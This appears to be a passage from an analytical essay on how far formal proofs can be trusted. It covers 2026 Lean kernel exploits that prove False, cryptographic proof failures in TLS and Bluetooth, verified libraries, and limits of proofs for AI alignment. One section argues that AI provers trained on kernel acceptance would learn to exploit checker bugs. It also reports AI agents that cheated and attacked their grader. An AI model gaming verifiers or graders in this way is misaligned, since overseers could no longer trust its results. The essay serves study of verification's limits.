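Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, each of which needs a deliberately constructed input. The fixes first appeared on 21 August, in version 4.33.1, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describes all three.

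One fault came from the way the kernel stores results to save time. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never declares different things equal, but it misses some true equalities, so it may find that a equals b and b equals c but not that a equals c. The kernel stored equal expressions in groups, so after the first two results it also treated a and c as equal. Its answer therefore depended on what it had checked earlier. A crafted input used this to make the kernel generate a computation rule that didn't match its stated type, and derived False from the mismatch. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this fault. nanoda and lean-inductive-models, a new checker by Joachim Breitner, caught both.

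Another fault concerned the separation between proofs and data. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. Two people could prove that some number is below 5, one by giving 0 and the other by giving 1. If Lean let users extract the number from such a proof, equal proofs would give equal numbers, so 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore blocks the extraction of data from proofs, but it must first identify which expressions are proofs. When it couldn't reduce an expression's type far enough to tell, it treated the expression as not a proof instead of rejecting it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) reports that nanoda accepted the bogus proof too. The developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, does not have this fault, although it shared the one behind the Collatz file because its author had copied that part of the official design.

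The last fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that manages memory. The runtime counts how many places use each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it wrapped round after about 4.3 billion uses. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the kernel use memory that the runtime had already freed, and exploit this to prove False. nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so it was immune.

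None of these checkers handled every case correctly. nanoda withstood the cache and memory exploits but accepted the one that extracted data from a proof, and an older version of it accepted the Collatz file.

### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with some of the most advanced mathematics of the time. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a Lean "proof" that is a few lines long. The company found it while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6.

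The error was in Lean's compiled code, not its kernel. Lean defines a function that extracts part of a string, and for speed it also has a compiled version of the function. Given a request for one byte at an extremely large position, the definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. The command native_decide lets a proof use the result of compiled code. Trail of Bits proved by ordinary evaluation that the extracted part was empty and by native_decide that it wasn't, and Fermat's theorem followed from the contradiction.

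A user could detect this trick by reading the list of axioms, because native_decide adds an axiom stating that the compiled result is correct. The proof therefore relies on the compiler as well as the kernel. Lean's developers proposed a fix for the memory error about 90 minutes after the report and merged it about three hours after the report. Repairing the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code took five days.

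### When the prover looks for faults

Yudkowsky's argument treats errors as accidents. An honest mathematician's mistake will almost never happen to fit a gap in the kernel. But if developers train an AI system with a reward for every proof the kernel accepts, the system receives the same reward for an exploit as for a real proof. If the statement is false, only an exploit can earn the reward, and an exploit that proves False can be used to prove any statement. Training would then favour a system that finds such exploits.

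A long proof gives a hostile author more room to hide one strange declaration, even though the extra steps don't make a sound kernel less reliable.

The evidence for this concern is still indirect. Hulin, Selsam and Trail of Bits were using models to help look for faults, which shows that current models are good at the task. Other evidence suggests that systems attack their checkers without being told to. Kang and Kim report that in the July incident at Hugging Face, most of OpenAI's agents had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating, and they attacked the program that graded them before anything else. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* recommends treating AI colleagues as likely to cheat in this way. It could not cite a case in which a proof of False had helped a model mislead anyone, but it predicted that the risk would grow as the tools improve. One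 reader, who checks AI-written Lean for such tricks, replied that he had not seen any. He blamed Lean's weaknesses on a lack of effort, not on any fundamental difficulty, and he knew of no holes in the kernel. Holes in the kernel came to light in the summer of 2026, though the speed of the repairs gives some support to the rest of his reply.

Kumar's file attracted attention because it claimed to settle a famous problem in a direction that few mathematicians expected, and even then nobody identified the fault for three days. A forged proof that a controller never exceeds its limits would surprise nobody, because the people who asked for it would have hoped for that result. Yudkowsky's proposal is especially vulnerable to such forgeries because the system writing the proofs would be the one whose safety is in question.

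### AI-written mathematics

People already depend on kernels to check proofs they can't read. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic announced a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 150 days. In practice, readers can check the statement, the definitions and the list of axioms, and must leave the rest to the kernel.

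In October 2026 OpenAI released manuscripts that an unreleased model had written after receiving about four thousand problems. Kang and Kim report 722 manuscripts in 372 families at release and 719 manuscripts a few days later. Many include Lean files, which OpenAI built on a version of Lean released after the summer's fixes. Others have no formal proof, and OpenAI warned that some of those could have problems. Readers of these are in the same position as readers of Rogaway's paper in 2004, but with hundreds of papers at once.

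The catalogue of Lean files lists its review status as unchecked. One entry states that the Riemann zeta function ζ(s), whose zeros govern how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros where the real part of s is greater than 7/8. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which would put the limit at 1/2, but it would still be a major result. If the kernel is sound and accepts the file, the statement in the file is a theorem. Someone still has to confirm that the file's definitions of ζ and the region match the ones number theorists use. OpenAI also listed this result as one of two that did not follow its usual production procedure.

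The Lean file reduces the work, because a specialist can review a statement and a few definitions much faster than a long argument. But an "unchecked" entry has not yet had even that review, so the kernel's acceptance alone does not confirm the headline result.

### Neural-network verifiers

Programs that certify image classifiers are harder to trust than proof kernels. A kernel checks a proof that something else has found, but a neural-network verifier usually searches for the argument itself and reports only that a network is safe, so all of its search code must be trusted too. It also does most of its arithmetic in rounded numbers. In single precision, 16,777,216 − (16,777,216 + 1) comes out as 0 instead of −1, so a verifier that ignores rounding error could wrongly certify that the result is not negative.

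Jia and Rinard's counterexamples depended on a related gap between exact arithmetic and the arithmetic the running network uses. A verifier can also have ordinary programming errors, which are hard to notice. If it wrongly reports that no harmful input exists, there is no failed step to inspect, and attackers may not find the input either. Developers can test for such errors by building networks with a known harmful input that the usual attacks miss, then checking whether the verifier still certifies them. Passing these tests doesn't rule out other errors. A better remedy is for the verifier to write out its reasoning in a form that a small separate program can check, much as Lean checks the proofs its search programs find.

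### Defences and their limits

A small kernel is the oldest defence, because people are more likely to be able to read all of a short program. But several of the 2026 faults in Lean's kernel were in features that make it faster or more convenient, such as the nested types and the store of equalities. Removing these features would make proofs longer or slower to check, which is a serious drawback when a proof runs to millions of lines. Lean's developers have instead added checks within the kernel. For example, it now verifies the computation rules it generates, which blocks the kind of mismatch that the OpenAI agent exploited. It also rejects numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, unless the user raises the limit.

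Checking a proof in a separate process protects against a metaprogram that tampers with the kernel while it runs. This would have stopped Hulin's fault but not the Collatz file, because its bad declaration was part of the proof and was still there after the export. Reading the list of axioms would have exposed the Fermat trick but did not help with Brossard's proof that 0 = 1.

Several independent checkers give more protection than one, but multiplying their error rates overstates how much. If each of two checkers accepts one accidentally faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept one in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to someone looking for faults, who needs to find one in each checker and combine them in one proof. The second checker adds to his work but doesn't multiply it. The Collatz file combined faults this way. Checkers may also share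 mistakes, as lean4lean did through copied code and nanoda did when it accepted data extracted from a proof.

Developers could also prove the kernel correct in another proof assistant, which Kang and Kim list among the ways of handling the risk. If its description of the kernel were complete, such a proof would probably catch faults like the missing check on the unused parameter, but it would need a checker of its own. It would also have to cover the software the kernel depends on. Until August 2026, the official Linux releases of Lean used version 6.1.2 of the GMP library for arithmetic on very large numbers. According to The Lean Language Reference, bugs in versions before 6.3.0 can lead Lean to wrong results in rare cases. A proof about the kernel's own code would not have revealed these bugs.

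## What imperfect proofs did for cryptography

A list of broken proofs can't show whether proofs made cryptography safer, because it omits the flaws that proofs helped designers remove before release and gives no failure rate for systems without proofs. A clean test would have matched teams design the same protocol with and without proofs, but no one has done this. The closest example is TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard protocol for protecting web connections. Its designers repaired it after attacks for almost twenty years, then invited researchers to analyse the next version before releasing it. The location of bugs in software that comes with proofs also provides evidence.

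### How a flawed proof can help designers

Koblitz and Menezes have criticised security proofs since 2004, but they also list several benefits. Proofs push authors to be precise and complete. A theorem rules out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on other attacks and on the theorem's assumptions. If a designer can't construct a reduction, the obstacle may be a real flaw that the designer can remove.

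TLS 1.0, from 1999, had a flaw of this sort. It could encrypt data in CBC mode, the method that SSH connections mostly used. In CBC mode, the sender combines each block of data with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it, so the first block of a packet needs a starting block to combine with. In 2001 the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined CBC with a MAC was secure, but he assumed a new random starting block for every packet. TLS 1.0 used the last ciphertext block of the previous packet, which anyone watching the network had already seen.

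This lets an attacker test guesses. Suppose the victim's browser combined a secret block with the ciphertext block 0110 before encrypting it, and the starting block for the next packet is 1010. To test whether the secret is 0011, the attacker gets the browser to send 0011 ⊕ 0110 ⊕ 1010, which is 1111, at the start of the next packet. The browser combines 1111 with 1010 and encrypts the result, 0101. If the secret was 0011, the browser encrypted 0101 the first time too, because 0011 ⊕ 0110 = 0101. So if the new ciphertext block matches the old one, the guess was right.

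Rogaway had described the underlying problem in 1995. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018) recounts how two hackers, Duong and Rizzo, turned it into a working attack, BEAST, in 2011. BEAST used malicious code on a web page to recover the cookies that keep people logged in. Any attempt to prove TLS 1.0 secure with its real starting blocks would have failed, because an attacker who can test guesses can also tell two encrypted messages apart. Krawczyk's simplification let the proof go through even though the protocol was still flawed.

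Writing the definition can help even before anyone attempts a proof. Adam Chlipala, who works on machine-checked proofs about software, compares it to a strict code review. In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, he argues that formal languages often force engineers to consider every case, and that engineers who have to write the proofs will resist complicated designs. The 2002 analysis of SSH is an example of a definition helping, since it showed that the standard protocol failed the strict definition of secrecy.

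A reduction also concentrates the search for attacks. If ten schemes are each as hard to break as factoring, every attempt to find a faster factoring method tests all ten. But this depends on people wanting to study the problem. Koblitz and Menezes point out that if someone solves an obscure problem invented for one proof, the designers may publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem, and the solver's work is wasted.

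Proofs can also make a design worse. When Krawczyk modified MQV, a protocol two parties use to agree on a key, he dropped a step that checked the other party's public key, because his proof didn't seem to need it. Earlier designers had added that step to stop a known attack. His proof turned out to be flawed, and some versions of his protocol were open to the same attack.

### Repairing TLS after each attack

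Netscape released the first version of TLS, then called SSL, in 1995. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, took it over and published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008. Van der Merwe calls the process "design-release-break-patch".

Proofs were part of this cycle and did little to stop it. In 2003 researchers attacked the encryption that Krawczyk had analysed by exploiting its padding, the filler that brings a message up to a whole number of blocks. His model had left padding out. A server reacted differently to bad padding than to a bad MAC, and an attacker could use the difference to work out the text. TLS 1.1 made servers do almost the same work in both cases, leaving a small timing difference that the designers thought nobody could exploit. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved the TLS 1.1 method secure in a model where decryption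 doesn't reveal why it failed, and warned that the result might not hold otherwise. Two years later AlFardan and Paterson used the timing difference to recover text, in an attack called Lucky 13. The full repair took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library.

Some repairs created new problems. Many sites responded to BEAST by switching to RC4, a cipher whose keystream researchers already knew to be slightly predictable. Other researchers then used that weakness to recover encrypted text, and the IETF prohibited RC4 in TLS in 2015. Repairs also help only once people install them, and in February 2018 about 90 percent of the popular sites in one survey still supported TLS 1.0.

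Researchers had warned about several of these flaws long before anyone exploited them. BEAST came sixteen years after Rogaway's observation. John Kelsey described in 2002 how compressing data before encrypting it can reveal what it contains, and Duong and Rizzo used this against TLS in 2012. David Wagner and Bruce Schneier hinted in 1996 at attacks that mix strong and weak encryption options, and Logjam was such an attack in 2015. Earlier versions of TLS therefore had both proofs and critics who found real faults, but neither the provers' nor the critics' findings reliably made it into the standard before release.

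### Analysing TLS 1.3 before release

The IETF began drafting TLS 1.3 in spring 2014 and asked academics to look for weaknesses before finalizing it. According to the 2016 slides *TLS 1.3*, defects are hard to fix once a protocol is in use, and people were still finding problems in TLS 1.2. By then researchers had presented nine papers on the drafts at a dedicated workshop and published at least three security proofs.

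Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled draft 10 in Tamarin, the program that others later used on the Wi-Fi handshake. Tamarin treats encryption as unbreakable and considers how connections could interact when an attacker can replay, insert, delete and change messages. The draft's designers planned to let a server ask a client to prove its identity after the handshake, instead of during it. When the group added this feature to the model, they found what they call the delayed authentication attack, in which someone could impersonate a client. The feature did not officially join the protocol until draft 11, so the flaw came to light while the designers could still change the design easily. Another team analysed draft 18 and found an attack in which two parties share a key but disagree about whom they share it with.

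In a later model, published in 2017 in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues covered every handshake mode in the near-final draft 21 and proved most of the specified security requirements. The model covered six of the eight listed properties, leaving out protection against being forced onto an older version and the hiding of identities. They also found that a server may reject a client's certificate without telling the client. The client could then wrongly believe that the server had accepted its identity, which matters if an application relies on both sides having the same view.

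They published a copy of the TLS specification annotated to show which parts the model included and how, a guide that the 2016 SSH proofs had lacked. The work took a lot of effort, though, and the drafts changed so quickly that an analysis could be out of date within a few months.

In 2019, a year after the IETF published TLS 1.3, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* broke one of its authentication methods. In this method, two parties use a key they agreed on beforehand instead of certificates, and each treats knowledge of the key as proof of the other's identity. Suppose Alice and Bob share a key, and both of their machines can open and accept connections. Alice's machine tries to connect to Bob's, but an attacker sends its messages back to it. Her machine accepts them as an incoming connection because they were made with the shared key. It completes the handshake with itself and treats the connection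 as one to Bob. If Alice then sends Bob a request to delete his copy of a file, her own machine deletes her copy.

Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the Selfie attack on OpenSSL and traced it to a gap in the existing proofs. UMBC's *Searching for Selfie Attack in TLS 1.3 with CPSA* (2021) explains that one proof had ignored keys that the parties agree on outside TLS. Researchers who modelled this case found the attack with an automated protocol analyser, then proposed and verified two fixes. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who runs the company Symbolic Software, told a mailing list that the omission was unsurprising because formal work on TLS 1.3 had concentrated on other kinds of attack with much worse consequences (*selfie attack*, 2019). Selfie doesn't threaten ordinary web browsing, where websites prove their identity with certificates and browsers don't act as servers.

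The IETF now uses the analysis as an argument for the protocol. *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026), a standard from January 2026, gives the comprehensive security proofs as one reason that new protocols must use TLS 1.3 if they use TLS at all.

### Where cryptographic software fails

A protocol can be sound while the program that runs it has bugs. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing and Specter, 2021) collected the reported vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. Of these, 27.2 percent were cryptographic and 37.2 percent were memory-safety errors. A typical memory-safety error is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the space it reserved. This may let an attacker overwrite other data or run code. More complex libraries tended to be less secure.

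These figures show that a proof about a cryptographic method, even a perfect one, doesn't cover most of the vulnerabilities people found. They don't show that proofs made the cryptography safe, since cryptographic faults could be a small share of the total because memory faults are so common in this kind of software.

Proofs about the code itself can cover many of the rest. Chlipala points out that proving even an incomplete specification rules out the most common vulnerabilities. For a program that finds the shortest route through a network, an engineer might prove that it returns the shortest route, that it returns some route, or only that every place it returns is in the network. A buffer overflow would make all three theorems false, because an attacker could use it to make the program return anything.

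HACL*, a verified cryptographic library whose code Firefox and Linux include, has the longest record of this kind. Its developers proved that its algorithms are free of memory errors and match high-level mathematical descriptions. The tools generate about 135,000 lines of code from the verified source, and another 1,800 unverified lines connect it to particular machines. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Karthikeyan Bhargavan, one of the developers, reviews the library's first nine years of use. He reports that the team twice found mistakes in the mathematical descriptions, but users more often found bugs in the connecting code. He has an interest in the project's reputation and doesn't give a full count of the bugs, though he also describes its failures.

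A verified system's trusted base is everything it relies on that nobody verified. For HACL*, this includes the program that checks the proofs, the compilers that turn the source into machine code, and the system libraries. Some of these can undo a property that the source code had. For example, programmers write cryptographic code so that its running time doesn't depend on secrets, but a compiler can reintroduce the dependence when it optimizes the code for speed.

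Engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving neighbouring components together. For example, they can verify a program and the processor against the same description of the processor. A serious mistake in that description will then make the proof about the whole system fail, so nobody has to trust the description. The Wi-Fi handshake and its encryption had no such joint proof.

### A bug hunt in a verified library

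In 2026 AI systems began to produce verified software too. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into the Lean language without human help, got the new code to pass the test suite and proved it correct. The main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. In the April version, the theorem covered files smaller than a gigabyte.

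kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the search wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The agent used fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and look for crashes. In about 19 hours, sixteen fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. The agent also wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known attacks on zlib.

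It found two bugs. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, including 24 for a header. The largest number it can represent is 2^64 − 1, after which counting starts again from zero, so a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes reserved only 23. The program then read the file into that space, which was far too small. A small crafted ZIP file could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean released until then.

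The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. That is a good result, but it may be largely because Lean's rules prevent most memory errors even in unverified code. The search included no unverified Lean program for comparison. The agent also looked mainly for crashes, so it tested the central theorem only lightly. That theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a compressor and decompressor that both return the file unchanged would satisfy it. The proofs about the compression format have to exclude such a program.

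The experiment fits a pattern the blogger recalls from an earlier study. In 2011 Yang and colleagues used a program called CSmith to look for bugs in compilers, including CompCert, most of which its developers had verified. They found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen, where Bhargavan works, also makes libcrux, a newer cryptographic library with both verified and unverified parts. In February 2026 Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related code. Bhargavan replied that several bugs had been found, but none in the verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026) disputed his claim and accused Cryspen of closing Symbolic Software's proposed fixes and blocking its account.

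By June the count had grown to thirteen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports that nine were in unverified code. One of these made messages fail to decrypt in the part of the messaging app Signal that protects against quantum computers. Another could make a nonce repeat, the same mistake that an attacker induced in Wi-Fi. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a missing mathematical step in the description of ML-KEM.

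The two sides partly disagree about what counts as verified code. A program can still be correct when its specification contains a mistake, but the proof then gives no reason to think it is. Bhargavan acknowledges that such mistakes happened twice in HACL*. Kobeissi competes for attention in the same small field and has been in open conflict with Cryspen, so his choice of emphasis deserves some caution. Still, others can easily check specific errors like a wrong constant.

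Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how clearly they told users what the proofs covered and whether they reran the proofs automatically. In a second paper, *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examines the program that translates libcrux's source code into the proof checker's language. He argues that the translation can distort properties that matter for security, in which case the proof is about a slightly different program from the one people run. The translator is therefore also part of the trusted base.

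### Misplaced confidence

Koblitz and Menezes worry mainly about how people react to a proof. Practitioners may not realise that it depends on an idealised model, and researchers may decide that a proved protocol isn't worth studying further. Their example is Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices agree on a secret key. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that one form of pairing was secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke that form of pairing on every Bluetooth implementation.

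Each device picks a secret number and sends the other a point on an elliptic curve, with coordinates x and y. Each multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number, and both reach the same result, whose x-coordinate becomes the key. To detect anyone who replaces the points in transit, both devices display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the two numbers match. But this number depends only on the x-coordinates, so the attacker changes only the y-coordinates, setting both to 0.

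Adding a point with y = 0 to itself gives the curve's version of zero, so multiplying it by any even number also gives zero. Many implementations then set the key to 0. Each device's secret number is even half the time, so in a quarter of attempts both devices end up with the key 0, which the attacker knows. Lindell's proof was for a version that computes the six-digit number from the whole points. In that version, the two devices' numbers would have differed with probability 0.999999, and the owner would have noticed.

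This simple attack stayed hidden for nine years, and people took longer still to find the faults in WPA2 and OCB2. These cases show that a proof can fail to draw attention to a flaw, but they don't show that people would have looked harder without one. The flaw behind BEAST took sixteen years to become an attack even though Rogaway had published it, and Vanhoef started looking for the Wi-Fi flaw after an examiner asked whether a proved protocol was really secure.

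### Proofs or scrutiny

TLS 1.3 differed from earlier versions in more than its formal analysis. Its designers abandoned CBC mode, could learn from two decades of published attacks, and had many more people reading their drafts. Paterson and van der Merwe (2016), in *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS*, explain that academics had engaged little with the design of earlier versions, partly because the incentives rewarded attacks on finished protocols. Earlier versions had proofs too, so the existence of proofs can't account for the change. It probably mattered more that researchers analysed the real protocol in detail while the designers could still act on what they found.

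Scrutiny before release can catch flaws without a formal proof. In 2015 someone found an attack on a draft of the protocol that Let's Encrypt uses to check who owns a website before issuing it a free certificate. An attacker could create a key under which another person's signature also counted as his own, and so get a valid certificate for any website. The standard definition of a secure signature, from 1984, doesn't exclude this, so proving that the signatures met it would not have revealed the problem. Let's Encrypt fixed the protocol before anyone used it.

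On the other hand, some flaws are hard to find by reading. The delayed authentication attack on TLS 1.3 came from interactions between separate features, and a program that checks all their combinations has an advantage over a reviewer who considers them one at a time. Proofs deserve some credit for finding such flaws, even if a failed proof revealed this one.

The case for proofs is stronger in software. Researchers tested CompCert's verified and unverified parts with the same tool and found bugs only in the unverified ones. HACL*'s record is similar. This evidence is imperfect because developers tend to verify the parts that are easiest to specify, which might have had fewer bugs anyway. But extra attention to the verified parts is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the verified algorithms are much larger and more intricate than the code that connects them to a machine. This gives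 some support to the reply Wei Dai received, that proofs about what a program computes fail less often than proofs that nobody can break a cipher.

The verified systems with the best records were also heavily scrutinized. Alperen Keles, who writes about software testing and verification, recalls that people used to trust a "verified" compiler without reading its theorems because verification took so much work. Researchers staked their reputations on the compiler, reviewers examined it, and other projects built on it and found bugs. AI systems can now produce proofs without any of this. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand. He wants people to drop that phrase and say which properties they proved and what the proof relies on, as Anthropic and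 Google DeepMind did when they announced verified software in 2026.

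## How far the comparison carries over to AI alignment

CompCert and HACL* have held up better than many security proofs, so a lot depends on whether a proof about an AI system would resemble a proof about a compiler or a proof about a cipher. People who warn against relying on proofs of alignment usually have ciphers in mind. Their argument needs five premises:

1. An alignment guarantee has the same parts as a security proof: a definition, a model of the system, some assumptions and a chain of reasoning.
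2. Cryptographers have made mistakes in all four parts, and some of these mistakes went unnoticed for more than a decade.
3. People are at least as likely to make such mistakes in a proof about an AI system.
4. Somebody, or the AI system itself, will find a mistake and exploit it.
5. The harm will come before people can correct the mistake.

Therefore, people can't safely rely on a proof that an AI system is aligned.

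The broken systems described so far support the first two premises. Those premises show only that a proof can mislead, which Dalrymple and colleagues already accept. The conclusion also depends on the other three premises, and people who work on AI safety disagree about all of them.

### Defining harm

In the discussion under Wei Dai's comment, one participant suggested two possible reasons why proofs about algorithms fail less often than proofs about ciphers. Programmers can test an algorithm, so they seldom try to prove something false about it, and a correct answer is easier to define than a secure system. For example, a sorting program is correct if its output contains the same items as its input, in order, and a programmer can run it on a thousand lists before trying to prove anything. Running a cipher cannot show that it is unbreakable. The participant thought that friendliness would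 be even harder to test and define than security.

A reader of a later debate, who generally favours proofs about software, gave a more specific reason. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that it has no buffer overflows. But to prove that it will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, she would need a description of every server the program might reach, including the bugs. An alignment guarantee has to protect outsiders from the system, and there are far more ways to harm them than there are for outsiders to read a message protected by a cipher.

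Designers can respond by proving something narrower. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI. They also co-wrote the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. The best-known criticism of both papers is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and one of its main examples is a machine that makes DNA to order.

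Dalrymple and colleagues suggested proving that the risk of harm from such a machine stays below a stated bound. Dickson replied that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to people is to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A commenter objected that Dickson was attacking a straw man, because the proposals also included narrower goals, such as a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving this doesn't require simulating bodies. If the forbidden sequences are on a list, the proof only has to show that the machine never builds a string of letters containing one of them. Engineers already prove statements like this about software.

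However, the theorem wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list, or one that a customer assembles from several orders. The certificates for image classifiers had the same limit. A narrower property is easier to define correctly, but a proof of it covers less of the danger. So whether alignment proofs will have worse definitions than cryptographic ones depends on how much their designers try to prove.

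### Modelling the physical world

Dickson's broader objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a symbolic description of the world accurate enough for proofs to guarantee physical events. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. Their proofs didn't cover the landing, or what would happen if a transistor broke. According to the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

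He also points out that self-driving cars come without a proof that they won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money, and concludes that it must be far from practical. Omohundro answered that proofs are lacking partly because there is little demand for them. Most software doesn't face determined attackers, so testing works well enough and companies fix errors as they appear. Hardware designers use formal methods more because a faulty chip is expensive to replace.

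Omohundro also questioned whether a guarantee requires a complete model. Engineers have built millions of bridges using rules about materials and loads, and they know when those rules apply. If someone writes the rules in Lean, a computer can check that a new design follows them, and anyone can recheck the resulting certificate without trusting the designer. Another reader replied that the rules work only because designers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted a collapse could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still has a fatal flaw. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering standards would not withstand powerful adversaries, and said he therefore wanted proofs to cover every kind of attack available to a stated class of attackers.

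Omohundro noted that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical system. One of his examples was a weight on a spring. Without friction, its energy, ½mv² + ½kx², never changes. Here m is the weight's mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. If someone pulls the weight out 10 centimetres and lets go, the energy is ½k × 10². Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed 10 centimetres. This proves the limit for all future times without simulating the motion.

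So Dickson is wrong to suggest that a guarantee needs a full simulation of everything involved. But the proof about the spring assumes that nobody pushes the weight. A push adds energy, and the limit of 10 centimetres no longer holds. A proof that allows for pushes must include a maximum for how hard anyone can push. For an AI system, that means a maximum for what users, other machines and the system itself might do, and no law of physics sets one low enough to be useful.

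Even when the model is good, a customer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of her matches the one in the proof, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has no way to check which system is answering. Dickson thinks guarantees of this kind would require continual physical inspections, which AI companies would be reluctant to accept. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. Cryptography has had this problem too. Lindell's proof about Bluetooth was for a slightly different version of the protocol from the one in people's headphones.

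### Proofs about trained networks

The people who verified CompCert could write the compiler to be easy to reason about. Developers train a neural network rather than writing it by hand, and nobody chooses the individual numbers that determine its behaviour.

In an online discussion about which safety research is worth doing, one side said that information-security practitioners keep improving their defences rather than looking for airtight guarantees. Even RSA depends on the assumption that factoring is hard. A reader answered that cryptographers had produced valuable innovations by aiming for rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. The first side agreed about cryptography, but replied that theory is more limited for deep learning, and that encryption proofs don't show how to keep a private key private.

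Researchers might get round this by replacing the network with a program they can analyse. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automated method that turns a small trained network into equivalent Python code, then translates the code into Dafny, a language for verified programs. Applied to a network that had learned to add numbers, the method produced a proof that the extracted program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

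Tegmark called this a toy example. The method works here because a short program for addition exists. Developers train large networks mostly for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as holding a conversation. For those tasks, the method might not find a program short enough to verify. It could still be useful for parts of a larger system, such as a component that decides whether to allow a payment.

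Tegmark also suggested making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. This goes much further than the addition experiment can support. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected to this kind of gap between claims and evidence in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim.

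### What the halting problem rules out

Some critics argue that proofs of safety are impossible in principle. *Security Mindset*, a 2022 essay by someone who had worked in software security since 2000, has a part headed "Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible". The argument refers to the halting problem. No program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program will stop or run forever. Rice's theorem extends this result to every other non-trivial question about what programs compute, so no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it is safe.

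A reader replied that this rules out much less than the heading suggests. A checker can have three answers: "safe", "unsafe" and "I can't tell". Suppose it gives the answer "this stops" only when every loop in a program runs a fixed number of times. That answer will always be correct, but the checker will reject a program that takes a number from the user and repeatedly applies the Collatz rule until it reaches 1, even though that program probably always stops. The programmer can then rewrite the program or do without it. The essay's author accepted that people could probably design systems that a program can check, but still expected this to be very hard, and possible only if someone can formally define the properties that matter. Omohundro likewise wrote that he and Tegmark don't need to verify general software, because they would design theirs to be verifiable.

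Two papers from 2026 describe the limits in more detail, and both are consistent with this reply. As the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) indicates, a fixed set of rules must reject some safe programs, but it need not approve any dangerous ones. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verifier of a sufficiently general AI can be infallible, complete (approving every safe system) and fast at once. Developers who give up completeness can keep the other two, but their verifier will reject some safe designs.

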